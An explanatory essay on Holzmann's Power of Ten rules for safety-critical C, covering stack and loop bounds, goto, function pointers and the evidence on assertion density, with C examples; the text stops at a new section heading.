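# Gerard Holzmann's Power of Ten rules for safety-critical code

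## What the ten rules are and what they are for

The Power of Ten is a set of ten rules for writing C programs that lives or missions depend on. Gerard Holzmann, a computer scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), published the rules in *IEEE Computer* in June 2006, in an article titled *The Power of 10*. They forbid or limit features that many C programmers use every day, such as recursion and pointers to functions. Holzmann wanted programs to be simple enough for software tools to check their behavior as well as their coding style, including whether they can run out of memory or get stuck in a loop.

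Holzmann spent 23 years at Bell Laboratories, where he wrote Spin. Spin is a model checker, a program that searches the possible executions of a concurrent system for one that breaks a stated requirement. In 2003 he moved to JPL to lead its new Laboratory for Reliable Software. By then, thousands of institutions were using Spin, according to JPL (2003).

### Why C, and why it is hard to check

Most of the software that operates spacecraft relies on C, according to Seidel and Beier's *Bringing Rust to Safety-Critical Systems in Space* (2024). Landau's *cFS Overview* (2024) reports that more than 40 NASA missions have used the core Flight System, a reusable flight software framework. The central part of that framework is a C program, as NASA's *Core Flight Executive (cFE)* confirms. Newer languages are only beginning to be used in space. *Building SPARCS, an Ultraviolet Science CubeSat for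 Exoplanet Habitability Studies* (2025), written by the team behind a small ultraviolet telescope, states that to the team's knowledge no earlier space astrophysics mission had payload software entirely in Rust, a language with much stronger built-in memory checks than C.

There are good reasons to use C. Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2018) point out in *The MISRA C Coding Standard* that C compilers exist for almost any processor, that C gives programmers easy access to the hardware, and that programmers can roughly predict how long their code will take to run on a simple processor. Holzmann's own reason is that C, having been around so long, has mature compilers and many debuggers, test tools and source code analysers.

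The international standard for C leaves hundreds of behaviours not fully defined, according to Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2021) in *A Rationale-Based Classification of MISRA C Guidelines*. Their 2018 paper gives the example of storing the number 1 in 32 bits and shifting it left by 32 places. The standard imposes no requirement on the result. Intel processors from the 286 onwards use only the lowest five bits of the shift count, so they shift by 0 and the number stays 1, although one would expect zero because the only 1 has been shifted off the end. A program that depends on the result can pass every test on one machine and go wrong on another.

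C programs also run without automatic error checks, because such checks would slow the programs down. C does not stop a program from writing to the eleventh place of a ten-place array. The write may overwrite whatever data is next in memory, and the damage may surface much later in an unrelated part of the program. NASA Spinoff's *Tools Ensure Reliability of Critical Software* (2011) reports that NASA lost the Mars Global Surveyor in November 2006, after more than nine years of successful operation, because a software update had gone to the wrong memory address months before. The loss shows that one misplaced write can end a mission, but it is no argument for these ten rules in particular, because none of them governs how engineers upload an update.

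### What a tool can find out

Testers can only run a program on some of its possible inputs. A static analysis tool instead examines the source code without running it, and can in favourable cases establish something about every possible run. But Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no tool can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial question about how a program behaves, such as whether it ever stops. An analyser must therefore sometimes return "don't know". Bagnara and colleagues explain that if the tool's makers suppress that answer, real faults may go unreported, and if they report it as a violation, programmers have to sort through false alarms.

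Rice's result, however, is about programs in general, and many individual programs are easy to analyse. No tool can determine for every possible loop whether it ends, but any decent tool can recognise a loop that counts from 1 to 100. An organisation can therefore require its programmers to write only loops that a tool can easily check. Much of the Power of Ten applies this idea. Tools can't always determine how a program will behave, so the rules restrict the form of the code, which tools can check.

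Explaining the rules requires a few terms. A C program consists of functions, which are named pieces of code that call one another. A call graph has an arrow from each function to every function it calls. A function that calls itself, directly or through other functions, is recursive and creates a cycle in the graph. The stack is the region of memory that holds the local data of every function call in progress. It grows with each call and shrinks with each return. A program can also request memory while it runs, using C's `malloc`, and release it with `free`. This is called dynamic memory allocation, and the memory is called the heap. An assertion is a true-or-false test that a programmer puts in the code to check a condition that should always hold, such as that a fuel reading is not negative.

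### Holzmann's complaint about coding standards

A coding standard is a written set of rules on which language features programmers may use and how. Many existed by 2006, and Holzmann thought little of them. Most had well over 100 rules, and each new standard tended to be longer than the one before. Some rules, especially those on white space, looked to him like personal taste. Others guarded against unlikely errors that the organisation that wrote them had once made. Worst of all, tools could rarely check compliance thoroughly, and reviewing hundreds of thousands of lines by hand is often infeasible. The standards therefore had little effect on the code developers wrote.

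Holzmann had JPL in mind as much as anyone. In a 2009 NASA Tech Briefs interview, *Dr. Gerard Holzmann, Senior Research Scientist at the Laboratory for Reliable Software*, he recalled that every project would start with the previous project's standard and adjust it to the new lead's preferences. The resulting standards differed in mostly insignificant ways and contained "hundreds and hundreds of rules" that no developer seemed to take seriously. Meanwhile, the software kept growing. The Mariner 6 probe of 1969 flew with 128 words of assembler, which Holzmann equates in *Software Safety* to about 30 lines of C. The Mars Science Laboratory, in preparation at the time of the interview, was to carry more code than all earlier Mars missions combined.

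The obvious standard to check Holzmann's criticism against is MISRA C, which his article does not name. It grew out of the British motor industry, where Ford and Land Rover had each been drafting C rules, and first appeared in 1998. MISRA, the body that maintains it, now lists rail, aerospace, military and medical work among its uses. Holzmann was right about length, and the standard has grown since. The 2004 edition, current when he wrote, had 142 rules according to *A Domain-specific Language for High-reliability Software used in the JUICE SWI Instrument* (2017). By 2021 there were 175 guidelines, and AbsInt's *Astrée and RuleChecker release 25.04* gives a count of 223 rules for the 2025 edition.

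The rest of the complaint fits MISRA C less well. MISRA C leaves programming style to each organisation. Its 2004 edition already removed the option of using it without tools, and AbsInt's main analyser now supports 222 of the 223 rules, although it cannot always tell whether code breaks the rules about run-time behaviour. Organisations also use MISRA C. *BARR-C:2018 and MISRA C:2012* (2020) cites a survey of embedded software professionals in which MISRA C and another standard, BARR-C, together formed the main basis of the project rules followed by more than 40% of respondents. The survey measured adoption, so it is weak evidence of whether individual developers remember the rules.

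### The ten rules

Holzmann's remedy was a small set of rules, clear enough for people to understand and remember and specific enough for a tool to check mechanically. He set the maximum at ten and conceded that so few rules can't cover everything. He offers no derivation of that number, which was a judgement about what developers will put up with. He explained in the interview that he chose the rules by scanning the software-related anomalies of the past few decades of missions and listing the problems that kept recurring. The 2006 article does not mention this review, so its readers can't trace a given rule to the failures behind it.

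The table keeps the limits of the 2006 article and uses several C terms, which are defined here. `goto` jumps to another place in the same function, while `setjmp` and `longjmp` together let a program jump out of one function and back into an earlier one. The preprocessor rewrites the text of a program before compilation. It replaces macros (abbreviations) with their definitions, can paste two fragments into a single name, and includes or drops whole passages under conditional compilation. A pointer is a variable that holds a memory address, and dereferencing it means accessing what is stored there. A function pointer holds the address of a function, which lets the program choose which function to call at run time. A `typedef` gives a type a new name, and a nonvoid function returns a value.

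| No. | What the rule requires | What it makes checkable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very simple control flow only: no `goto`, `setjmp` or `longjmp`, and no direct or indirect recursion | That every chain of function calls comes to an end |
| 2 | A fixed upper bound on every loop, which a tool can trivially prove from the source code; for loops that should run for ever, such as a process scheduler, proof that they cannot end | That no loop runs away |
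| 3 | No dynamic memory allocation after initialization | That the program stays within a fixed area of memory |
| 4 | No function longer than one printed sheet, with one line per statement and per declaration: typically about 60 lines | Each function by itself, as a unit |
| 5 | At least two assertions per function on average, free of side effects, with an explicit recovery action when one fails; an assertion that a tool can prove will never fail, or never hold, breaks the rule | Whether the programmer's assumptions hold when the program runs |
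| 6 | Every data object declared at the smallest possible level of scope, so that as little code as possible can refer to it | Which statements could have set a wrong value |
| 7 | A check by each caller on the return value of nonvoid functions, and a check by each called function on all its parameters | That errors do not slip past unnoticed |
| 8 | Preprocessor use only for header files and simple macros that expand into complete syntactic units; no token pasting, variable argument lists or recursive macros; a minimum of conditional compilation | What code the compiler will really receive, and how many versions of it need testing |
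| 9 | No more than one level of dereferencing, none of it hidden in macros or `typedef` declarations; no function pointers | Where data flows, and which function each call reaches |
| 10 | Compilation from the first day with all warnings on, at the most pedantic setting, and none left; a daily check with at least one strong static analyser, preferably more, also with zero warnings | Whether today's changes brought in a problem that tools can already detect |

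The qualifying words in the rules affect what they require. Rule 3 allows a program to allocate memory as it starts up, so shortening it to a ban on `malloc` makes it stricter than Holzmann's version. Rule 5 sets an average number of assertions per function, so a three-line function can have none if longer ones have enough to meet the average.

Most of the ten rules meet Holzmann's own demand for mechanical checking. A tool can easily find a `goto` or count the lines of a function. The wording leaves room for judgement in a few places. A tool can confirm that a function tests its parameters, but only someone who knows the function's purpose can judge whether the tests are the right ones. Conditional compilation is limited to "a minimum", with no number given, although Holzmann suggests in his commentary that even large projects can rarely justify more than one or two such directives beyond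 the routine ones that stop a header file from being included twice. JPL tested the claim of checkability in practice by funding the company GrammaTech to adapt its analyser, CodeSonar, to the ten rules, and GrammaTech moved the changes into its commercial product in 2008, as NASA Spinoff reports.

Spacecraft software usually runs many tasks at once, and tasks that share data can corrupt it or block one another. The ten rules don't address these risks, which is a large omission. JPL (2009) observed the same gap in MISRA C:2004 when it drew on both sets of rules for its own C standard.

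### The bargain

Holzmann calls the rules "somewhat strict" and grants that some would call them draconian. Programmers who follow them give up freedom, and sometimes a shorter or more elegant solution, but can demonstrate more convincingly that the program will work as intended. He compares the rules to seat belts, which are a little uncomfortable until using them becomes second nature. A manuscript version of *The Power of Ten* describes the kind of code he means as the software that controls the airplane you fly on, a nuclear power plant a few miles from your home, or a spacecraft with astronauts aboard.

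Following the rules gives stronger evidence that a program is correct, but doesn't guarantee it. A program can obey all ten rules, end every loop on time, stay within its memory, and still steer a spacecraft in the wrong direction. The rules make certain kinds of failure easier to rule out, which leaves developers and testers more time for the kinds that no tool can detect without information about what the program is meant to do.

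The 2006 article gives very little evidence that the trade pays off in practice. Holzmann reports that JPL developers were using the rules experimentally on mission-critical software, "with encouraging results", and that after some initial reluctance they often found that the rules made their code safer. He gives no defect counts, names no project and doesn't compare code written with and without the rules. The article's one defect figure, that unit tests often find at least one defect per 10 to 100 lines, is for industrial software in general.

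The argument therefore has to depend on its logic, which is fairly strong for rules 1 to 3, where the link between the restriction and the proof is direct, and looser for a rule like the 60-line limit. Readers seem to have been persuaded of most of it. Holzmann recalled in the interview with NASA Tech Briefs that almost everyone who responded praised the set but objected to exactly one rule, and each objected to a different one. He took this as a sign that he had chosen well. It could equally mean that each rule interferes with somebody's legitimate work. He partly admits this, since he accepts that every rule has exceptions and asks only that programmers think hard about an exception and write down the justification.

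## Proving limits on running time and memory

Rules 1, 2 and 3, together with rule 9's ban on function pointers, let a tool calculate, before a program runs, the most memory and steps it could ever use. Most of the calculation is addition and multiplication. It works only if the call graph has no cycles, every loop has a known limit, and the program requests no more memory after startup.

### Adding up the stack

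A function's frame is the piece of stack that one call to it occupies. Here is an invented program with five functions and the size of each frame in bytes:

```
main (64)
 |-- read (96)  --> filter (160)
 |-- send (128) --> encode (224)
```

`main` calls either `read`, which calls `filter`, or `send`, which calls `encode`. The path through `read` needs 64 + 96 + 160 = 320 bytes, and the path through `send` needs 64 + 128 + 224 = 416 bytes. The two paths never occupy the stack at the same time, because one call must return and release its frame before `main` can make the other. The program therefore needs at most 416 bytes of stack, whatever its input.

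Suppose a programmer lets `encode` call `send` again when a message is too long for one packet. Each extra packet adds 128 + 224 = 352 bytes, so a ten-packet message needs 3,584 bytes. The call graph no longer gives a maximum. To find one, a tool would have to prove how long a message can get.

Holzmann restricts function pointers because even one can also prevent a tool from proving a bound. Suppose `filter` calls whichever function a certain variable points to. If the variable could hold the address of `read`, the program might be recursive. A tool that can't rule this out can't report a bound, even if no run of the program ever makes the call.

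Botcazou, Comar and Hainque, in *Compile-time stack requirements analysis with GCC*, describe adding this calculation to a widely used C compiler. One compiler option records the frame size of each function and another records the call graph. A separate program then searches the graph for the path that uses the most stack. It stops at the first cycle and reports it, and it treats a call through a pointer as a call to a function of unknown size. AdaCore's *The GNATstack Tool* lists the conditions under which a current tool of this kind is accurate: no recursion, no indirect calls, no local variables of variable size, and access to all the code, including system calls. Users can supply missing facts by hand in a text file, though AdaCore warns that this may take a fair amount of work.

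The 2006 rules have a small gap involving variable-sized locals. C's `alloca` function allocates stack space in an amount the program can choose at run time, so a program without recursion or heap allocation can still have no fixed stack limit. JPL addressed this in its 2009 C coding standard, which bans the use of routines including `alloca` and `malloc` after a task has initialized.

Testing is a poor substitute for the calculation. Engineers can fill an oversized stack with a known pattern, run the program and see how much of the pattern it overwrites, but tests usually cover only some of the possible paths. The worst case may also require several interrupts to arrive at nearly the same moment. An interrupt makes the processor pause the program and run a handler function, often on the same stack, so the 416 bytes above would need an allowance for handlers. The University of Utah page on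 its own stack tool describes the usual practice of adding a "fudge factor" to the deepest stack seen in testing, which can waste memory or still be too small.

*NASA has a list of 10 rules for software development*, a University of Otago teaching page, argues that Holzmann's article makes proving a stack limit sound easier than it is. The C standard doesn't fix how much stack a function uses, so the amount depends on the compiler, its version and its settings. The page's writer judges the rules from the standpoint of people who build compilers and applications, and accepts that spacecraft justify more inconvenience.

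Compilation can increase stack use, so a bound on the source code may not hold for the compiled program, according to *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009), which describes a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. The remedy is to analyse the compiled program and repeat the analysis whenever the compiler changes. The paper adds that a simple analysis of the compiled code can give the bound if the program has no recursion or function pointers, but for other programs the problem was still open at the time. Carbonneaux, Hoffmann and colleagues later built a verified compiler that carries bounds proved on C code over to the machine code, described in *End-to-End Verification of Stack-Space Bounds for C Programs* (2014). It derives the bounds automatically for non-recursive functions, but a person has to help construct the proof for recursive ones.

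JPL's standard also requires developers to leave safety margins where the operating system can't protect memory. It suggests reserving an area beyond each task's stack limit, filling it with an uncommon bit pattern, and having a monitoring task regularly check the pattern for damage. This can detect an overflow that the calculation missed, but only after it has happened.

### Recursion with a proved depth

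The Otago critic argues that a recursive function with a limit on its depth is as safe as a loop with a limit on its iterations. The critic adds, from experience, that replacing natural recursion with a hand-made stack turns clear code into buggy code. The critic is right about safety. If `send` in the example rejected any message of more than four packets, the worst case would be 416 + 3 × 352 = 1,472 bytes, and the designer could reserve that much. The CERT C guidance from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute likewise allows recursion and asks only that recursive functions not exhaust the stack.

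Tools can now prove some of these limits. *AProVE* (2023) describes a tool that proves that C programs terminate. It can analyse recursive functions, which an earlier version of its method could not. Dall'Olio's *CrossCheck II* (2026) presents a compiler plugin that accepts recursion if it can derive a bound. For a program that recursively finds the largest of 256 values, the plugin proves that the program makes at most 511 calls.

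However, the proved limits can be far too high. For a recursive merge sort of 256 items, the plugin assumes that each of the 511 calls takes as long as merging the whole list, although most calls handle a small part of it. For a recursive table lookup, it derives a recursion depth proportional to the size of the table, although the real depth grows only with the logarithm of that size. Engineers who reserved stack space based on that depth would waste most of the space.

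Finding a cycle in the call graph is much easier than proving a limit on how often the program goes round it, and in 2006 the tools depended on the ban on recursion. *The parallel implementation of the Astrée static analyzer* explains that Astrée, which analyses critical embedded code, did not handle recursive functions, and that this hardly mattered because guidelines for such code generally prohibited them. Today, a proven limit on recursion depth is a good reason for an exception. JPL nevertheless kept the ban as a "shall" rule, so a project wanting an exception must submit a written waiver request to experts from outside the project.

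### Loops that must end

The usual C loop for walking along a linked list, a chain of records in which each holds the address of the next, continues until it reaches an empty address. If a fault makes the last record point back to an earlier one, the loop never ends. Holzmann's remedy is an explicit limit, as in this function, which counts the records in a list:

```c
#define MAX_NODES 100

int list_length(const struct node *p)
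{
    int n;

    for (n = 0; n < MAX_NODES && p != NULL; n++) {
        p = p->next;
    }
    if (!c_assert(p == NULL)) {
        return ERROR;   /* too long, or circular */
    }
    return n;
}
```

The counter `n` starts at 0, rises by one on each pass and changes nowhere else, so a tool can verify that the loop makes at most 100 passes whatever the list contains. If records remain after that, the assertion `c_assert` fails and the function returns `ERROR`, a negative number that the caller can check for. The assertion holds for a list of exactly 100 records. A corrupted address that points outside the list may still crash the program despite the limit.

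Loops that wait for hardware also need a limit. A loop that repeats until a sensor reports that it is ready could run forever if the sensor fails, so the programmer has to make the loop count its attempts and stop after a fixed number.

JPL suggests that ordinary `for` loops can meet the requirement if the body neither refers to nor modifies the loop variables. Taken literally, this would rule out using the loop counter to index an array, as many loops do. The proof requires only that the body not change the counter.

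### Loops that must never end

Some loops should run for as long as the machine is on, such as the one in which a scheduler repeatedly chooses the next task. For these loops, rule 2 requires proof that they cannot end. In C, a programmer can write `for (;;)`, which has no exit condition, and make sure the body doesn't contain a `break`, a `return` or a call that ends the program. Each pass should still finish in bounded time, so the loops and calls inside the body need their own limits.

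The 2006 rule gives tools no way to identify loops that are meant to be endless. JPL's version solves this by requiring the programmer to mark such a loop with the comment `/* @non-terminating@ */`. It allows one per task, for receiving and processing requests. A tool can then require a bound for every unmarked loop. The new wording is weaker in that it no longer requires proof that the marked loop can't end.

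### Why an unproved bound counts as a violation

Rice's result means that no tool can always tell whether a program stops. Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2022) give the classic proof in C in *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability*. Suppose a function `halts` takes a program and an input and always correctly reports whether the program stops on that input. One could then write a second program that takes the name of a source file and calls `halts` to check whether the program in that file stops when its input is its own source. The second program loops forever if `halts` returns yes and stops if it returns no. When run on its own source file, the second program therefore does the opposite of what `halts` reports, so nobody can write a `halts` that is always correct.

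Limits on running time and memory remain hard to prove after exotic language features are banned. Dall'Olio (2026) notes in *CrossCheck I* that the difficulty persists even for loops restricted to polynomial arithmetic on whole numbers.

Rule 2 avoids the problem by requiring that a tool be able to prove a loop's bound. If the tool cannot find a proof, Holzmann counts the loop as a violation. Programmers must therefore rewrite some loops that would always have ended, but if the tool is sound, no endless loop can pass as a bounded one.

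The bans on recursion and function pointers work together in a similar way. MISRA C also forbids recursion, but Bagnara and colleagues classify its rule as undecidable because a recursive call in unreachable code doesn't violate it and because function pointers can hide calls. They explain that the rule would be decidable if it ignored reachability and prohibited function pointers. Rules 1 and 9 of the Power of Ten, read strictly, do both.

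The proof's success rate depends on the code. Dall'Olio tested the plugin on 29 small programs from TACLeBench, a benchmark collection for timing analysis, without adding hints to the code. The plugin found bounds for 142 of the 220 loops, and 131 of them exactly matched the benchmark's own. The other 78 loops, more than a third, would break rule 2 as written if the plugin were the checking tool. However, nobody had written the benchmarks to satisfy the rule, and an explicit counter would fix many such loops. On CMSIS-DSP, a signal-processing library for small processors, the plugin bounded 616 of 786 functions after Dall'Olio assumed ranges for their inputs.

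Holzmann required that proving a loop's bound be "trivially possible". JPL's loop rule drops "trivially" and requires only that a tool can affirm that a bound exists, which permits the use of stronger analysers.

### A bound can be too large to matter

A program can satisfy rule 2 and still take too long to be useful. Three nested loops of a million steps each perform 10<sup>18</sup> steps, which take about 32 years at a billion steps a second. The Otago critic makes the same point with ten nested loops that each count to a billion, and concludes that bounds must be reasonably tight and that a program should treat reaching an artificial limit as an error. Holzmann's linked-list advice already includes the error, but his rule doesn't require tight bounds.

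Engineers therefore need a deadline as well as a bound, and the bounds allow a tool to check the deadline. The worst-case time for a sequence of statements is the sum of their worst-case times. For an `if`, it is the time for the test plus the time for the slowest branch. For a loop that runs at most *K* times, it is *K* times the time for the test and body, plus the time for one last test. Without recursion, a tool can start with the functions that call no others and work upwards to `main`. Dall'Olio's plugin applies these rules and rejects a function whose total time exceeds its stated deadline.

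The plugin counts abstract operations, and converting them into seconds requires a model of the processor. Timing analysis also needs loop bounds, which Rule 2 supplies. This is useful because engineers often still write those bounds by hand.

### Memory fixed at start-up

Rule 3 bans dynamic memory allocation after start-up, which makes it possible to limit the heap as well as the stack. Holzmann's reasons for the rule are that the time `malloc` takes is often unpredictable and that programmers make characteristic mistakes with it, such as forgetting to release memory or using it after releasing it. If a program allocates everything at start-up, the total memory it needs is the sum of its fixed data, start-up allocations and worst-case stack. To comply, a team has to decide in advance how many messages or records the program may hold at once, and what it will do if another arrives when there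 is no room.

Programmers can get round the rule by writing their own allocator. The Otago critic gives a short example in which the program sets aside an array of records, keeps a list of the free ones, and has one function that hands out a record and another that takes it back. The program never calls `malloc`, but it can still have the same kinds of memory errors. If one part of the program gives back a record but keeps its address, and another part then receives the same record, each can overwrite the other's data. A memory checker that tracks `malloc` and `free` won't detect this. The critic considers such a pool worse than the real heap because its memory stays reserved even when the program needs it for something else.

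That last objection is weak for a spacecraft, because the rule is meant to reserve memory for the worst case. A pool of equal-sized records also keeps the total fixed and makes each request quick and predictable. But with a pool, code can again use a record after releasing it, so a team that allows pools can't claim that rule 3 has eliminated such errors.

The critic's alternative is to use an allocator with known behaviour and prove that the memory in use never exceeds a known amount. Garbage collectors exist for hard real-time systems, which suggests that dynamic allocation can be predictable. The critic's approach could be as effective as the ban, but it takes more work, because the team has to bound the data in use at every moment and show that free memory can't break up into pieces too small for the next request. JPL kept the ban as a "shall" rule.

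### The case for `goto`

Rule 1 also bans `goto`, and the objection is that many C programmers use it to handle errors. C has no built-in exception handling, so when an error occurs, they jump to a block at the end of the function that releases the resources it has acquired.

*An Empirical Study of Goto in C Code from GitHub Repositories* (Nagappan, Robbes and colleagues, 2015) examined how programmers use `goto`. Of the 2,150,387 C files it covered, from 11,627 projects, 11.47% contained a `goto`. The researchers randomly selected 384 of the files with a `goto`, picked one function from each and classified its jumps by hand. About 80% of the functions used `goto` to handle errors and 40% used it to clean up, and many did both. Only 6% contained what the researchers called spaghetti code, where one jump leads to a block containing another. The margin of error was five percentage points.

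The researchers also examined bug fixes made in six open-source projects during the 180 days after a release. In four projects, no fix removed or altered a `goto`. About a dozen fixes in the other two did, but none because the `goto` had caused the bug.

This is good evidence that most programmers use `goto` in an orderly way, but weaker evidence that `goto` is harmless, because the study could not detect faults that testers caught before release or time people lost reading the code. About 85% of the sampled files were system or network code, which has something in common with flight software, but this was not a sample of safety-critical programs.

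Holzmann was mainly concerned with analysis by tools, for which the direction of a `goto` jump matters. Unlike a forward jump to clean-up code, a backward jump can create a loop, and 9% of the sampled functions used `goto` this way. *The ACPATH Metric* (2016) explains that the 2012 edition of MISRA C only advises against `goto` in general but requires a formal deviation for a backward jump. This distinction seems to fit the evidence better than a total ban.

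Holzmann allows more than one `return` in a function, so programmers can still leave it early. Because of Rule 3, there is usually no heap memory to release, but locks must still be released and open files closed. A programmer can handle this by splitting the function in two. The outer function takes the lock, calls an inner function that returns as soon as anything goes wrong, and then releases the lock in a single place.

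The ban on `setjmp` and `longjmp` is less of a burden. The Otago critic objects that they are C's means of handling exceptions, but Nagappan and colleagues found `setjmp` in just one file of their sample. JPL kept both bans, with no exemptions, on the principle that critical code should be "trivially correct".

### Function pointers and dispatch tables

Function pointers are harder to give up. The Otago critic's example is a function that integrates any mathematical function passed to it. Without function pointers, the programmer has to number the possible functions and choose between them with a `switch` statement. When the critic wrote that version with four functions, numbered 0 to 3, and asked for number 4, two compilers and a static checker at their strictest settings gave no warning. An assertion in a default branch would catch the mistake at run time, but the rule has still introduced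 an error that was not possible before.

Device drivers raise the same issue. A program that communicates over several kinds of channel often stores pointers to each channel's `send` and `receive` functions, so that the rest of the code doesn't have to depend on which kind is in use.

Tools can also handle function pointers better than the ban implies. According to the critic, data-flow analysis can find a pointer's possible targets in most programs. Botcazou and colleagues note that a compiler can list candidates by checking the functions' types and which functions the program refers to by address. Astrée analyses each possible target separately and merges the results.

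Holzmann's 2006 rule forbids function pointers, but his commentary allows them with a very strong justification. JPL's standard moved the exception into the rule itself, which states that programs "should" not use non-constant function pointers. Developers may deviate from a "should" rule with adequate justification and don't need the waiver required for a "shall" rule. The standard's commentary also describes proving that a program has no recursion as "difficult", where Holzmann had written "impossible".

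The word "non-constant" makes room for a dispatch table that never changes:

```c
static int (* const handler[3])(int) = { start, stop, reset };
```

A tool can read all three possible targets from this line, add an arrow to the call graph for each, and continue the stack calculation. The program must check the index before using it, since `handler[3]` is past the end of the table and could make the processor jump to an arbitrary address. For pointers that change at run time, JPL asks developers to provide some other guarantee that the program has no recursion.

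## Catching errors and keeping code readable

A program can stay within its limits on time and memory and still compute with wrong values. Rule 5 requires assertions, which catch some of those values while the program runs. The remaining rules mostly keep code easy for people and tools to check for mistakes before it runs.

### What to assert, and what to do when it fails

Programmers should reserve assertions for conditions that can be false only if the program or the machine has gone wrong. Holzmann suggests testing what must hold when a function starts and when it returns, the values of parameters and results, and loop invariants, which are conditions that hold on every pass of a loop. For example, an assertion can check that the count of packets received is not negative. Ordinary code should handle lost radio packets, because packets get lost in normal operation.

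The test must have no side effects, meaning that evaluating it must change nothing. C's standard `assert` shows why. When the test fails, it prints a message and calls `abort`, which ends the program, and programmers generally turn it off before deployment, according to Carnegie Mellon's SEI. Suppose a loop contains this line:

```c
assert(++n <= MAX_NODES);
```

During testing, the line counts the passes and enforces the limit. In the delivered program, the compiler drops the whole line, so `n` never increases and any other code that relies on the count goes wrong. The programmer should increase `n` in a separate statement and assert only that `n <= MAX_NODES`.

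Ending the program is seldom the right response to a failed assertion on a spacecraft. The recovery action that rule 5 requires can be to return an error to the calling function. The caller must then check for the error, as rule 7 requires, and some part of the program must eventually decide what to do. On the Curiosity rover, which landed on Mars in 2012, a failed assertion triggers the fault-protection system. By default, this system puts the spacecraft into a safe state so that engineers can find the cause before normal operation resumes. The default can't suit every phase of a mission, since a spacecraft minutes from landing has no time to wait for instructions from Earth.

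### A worked example with a mistake in it

JPL recommends writing assertions like this:

```c
if (!c_assert(p >= 0) == true) {
    return ERROR;
}
```

The macro `c_assert` should yield true if the test holds. Otherwise it should log the failure and yield false. Here is JPL's definition for use during testing, with the arguments of the logging function left out:

```c
#define c_assert(e) ((e) ? (true) : tst_debugging(...), false)
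```

The operator `?:` picks the value before the colon if the test is true and the one after it if not. The comma operator evaluates what is on its left, discards the result and yields what is on its right. In C's grammar the comma binds more loosely than `?:`, so the compiler groups the definition like this:

```c
(((e) ? (true) : tst_debugging(...)), false)
```

The macro therefore always yields false. If `p` is 5, the assertion holds and the program logs nothing, but the function still returns `ERROR`. The repair is a pair of parentheses around the logging call and the final `false`:

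```c
#define c_assert(e) ((e) ? (true) : (tst_debugging(...), false))
```

The mistake is probably only in the document, because a program built with the printed macro would fail at its first assertion. A compiler at its pedantic setting should report the mistake if `tst_debugging` returns no value, because the macro then has a value on one side of the colon and none on the other, which standard C forbids. If the function returns an integer, as `printf` does, the faulty macro is legal C.

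The University of Otago critic finds the example ugly, since `== true` adds nothing, and proposes a macro that combines the test with the return. That macro won't compile, because its logging code refers to a parameter `s` that doesn't exist.

### How many assertions

JPL changed the required number twice. Its 2009 standard replaced the average of two per function with at least one in every function of more than 10 lines, and made that a "should". For Curiosity, JPL then required assertions to make up 2% of the code, both in the flight software as a whole and in each module. The three versions differ a good deal in what they demand:

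| Version | Requirement | Share for a 12-line function | Share for a 60-line function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Two per function on average | 2 | 2 |
| 2009 | One in each function over 10 lines | 1 | 1 |
| Curiosity | 2% of lines | 0.24 | 1.2 |

The 2006 rule and the rover's requirement would agree only if functions averaged 100 lines, which rule 4 forbids, so the rover's requirement was looser. Its advantage is that it uses a percentage of lines, which doesn't change when a programmer splits one function into two. Under the 2006 rule, the programmer would need two more assertions to keep the average up, which discourages the short functions that rule 4 is supposed to produce.

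Curiosity's flight software had about one assertion per 44 lines (2.26%), well above earlier missions. Holzmann puts Microsoft Office at 250,000 assertions in 25 million lines (1%). The Otago critic, who says no real code has ever had too many assertions, counted one per 43 lines in their own Smalltalk system. In an open-source project from a large telecoms company, only 23 of 704 files had any.

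### Do more assertions mean fewer faults?

Holzmann's 2006 article states that the odds of catching defects rise significantly with assertion density, but it cites no study. He later used one in his slides, *Assessing the Relationship between Software Assertions and Code Quality* (Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Ball, 2006), which examined two commercial components at Microsoft whose developers used assertions systematically. Files with a higher density of assertions had a lower density of faults, and the relationship was statistically significant. Assertions had also detected a large percentage of the faults in the bug database.

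*Assert Use in GitHub Projects*, by Casalnuovo, Devanbu and colleagues, describes the relationship as a small negative correlation. This doesn't show that the assertions were the cause. *Exploding Software-Engineering Myths*, Microsoft's own account of the research, written by Chang, reports that the engineers who used assertions productively tended to be well trained and experienced, and such people may write better code anyway. The researchers also believed that enforcing assertions would not work well and that teams needed a culture of using them, which casts some doubt on a rule that sets a quota.

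Later, larger studies have had conflicting results. Casalnuovo and colleagues analysed 69 popular C and C++ projects and at first found slightly fewer defects in functions with assertions. They then discovered that their tool had often credited changes to the wrong function, for instance by assigning a newly added function to the one above it. After correcting this, they found in their replication that each added assertion was associated with about 3% higher odds that a function had a defect, though assertions explained far less than 1% of the variation. They concluded that there was no evidence of a general effect. Only 5.9% of the C functions contained an assertion, so the rule's average of two per function is far from common practice.

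Kochhar and Lo (2017), in *Revisiting assert use in GitHub projects*, found the opposite relationship in 185 Java projects. The first assertion in a method was associated with 3.2% fewer bugs, and each further one with 1.3% fewer. But they extracted method names from the version history with the same command as the original C study, so the same error may affect their figures. *Assert Use and Defectiveness in Industrial Code* (2021) found only limited support for a benefit in the test classes of two industrial Java systems, where assertions serve a different purpose from those in flight code. All these studies are also hard to interpret because a file with many assertions may have a high bug count simply because the assertions exposed the bugs.

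Experiments with deliberately planted faults avoid that difficulty. In one that Casalnuovo and colleagues review, Java's built-in checks found 11% of the faults, and assertions caught 53% of the rest. In another, adding assertions made faults easier to locate only up to a point, and their quality mattered more than their number. The evidence therefore gives good support for well-chosen assertions but only weak support for any particular density. A quota is useful mainly for finding modules with no assertions.

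### Switching assertions off

Holzmann lets programmers disable selected assertions after testing in performance-critical code, on the grounds that assertions have no side effects. But disabling an assertion also disables the recovery action that follows a failure, so the program behaves the same only while every assertion holds. In his example, a function returns `ERROR` if `c_assert` finds that `p` is negative. If a programmer disables `c_assert` by making it always yield true, the function never reaches `return ERROR` and continues with a negative `p`.

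JPL's 2009 standard repeats the permission but also describes a better arrangement, keeping the test in flight and replacing only the logging routine. Engineers disabled assertions after testing on missions before Curiosity, but left them all on for Curiosity. That seems the right default, because the recovery code is there to handle faults that survive testing. A team that can't spare the execution time should first measure which assertions are slow, and then work out what the code will do with a bad value if the check is removed.

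### Assertions that a tool can prove

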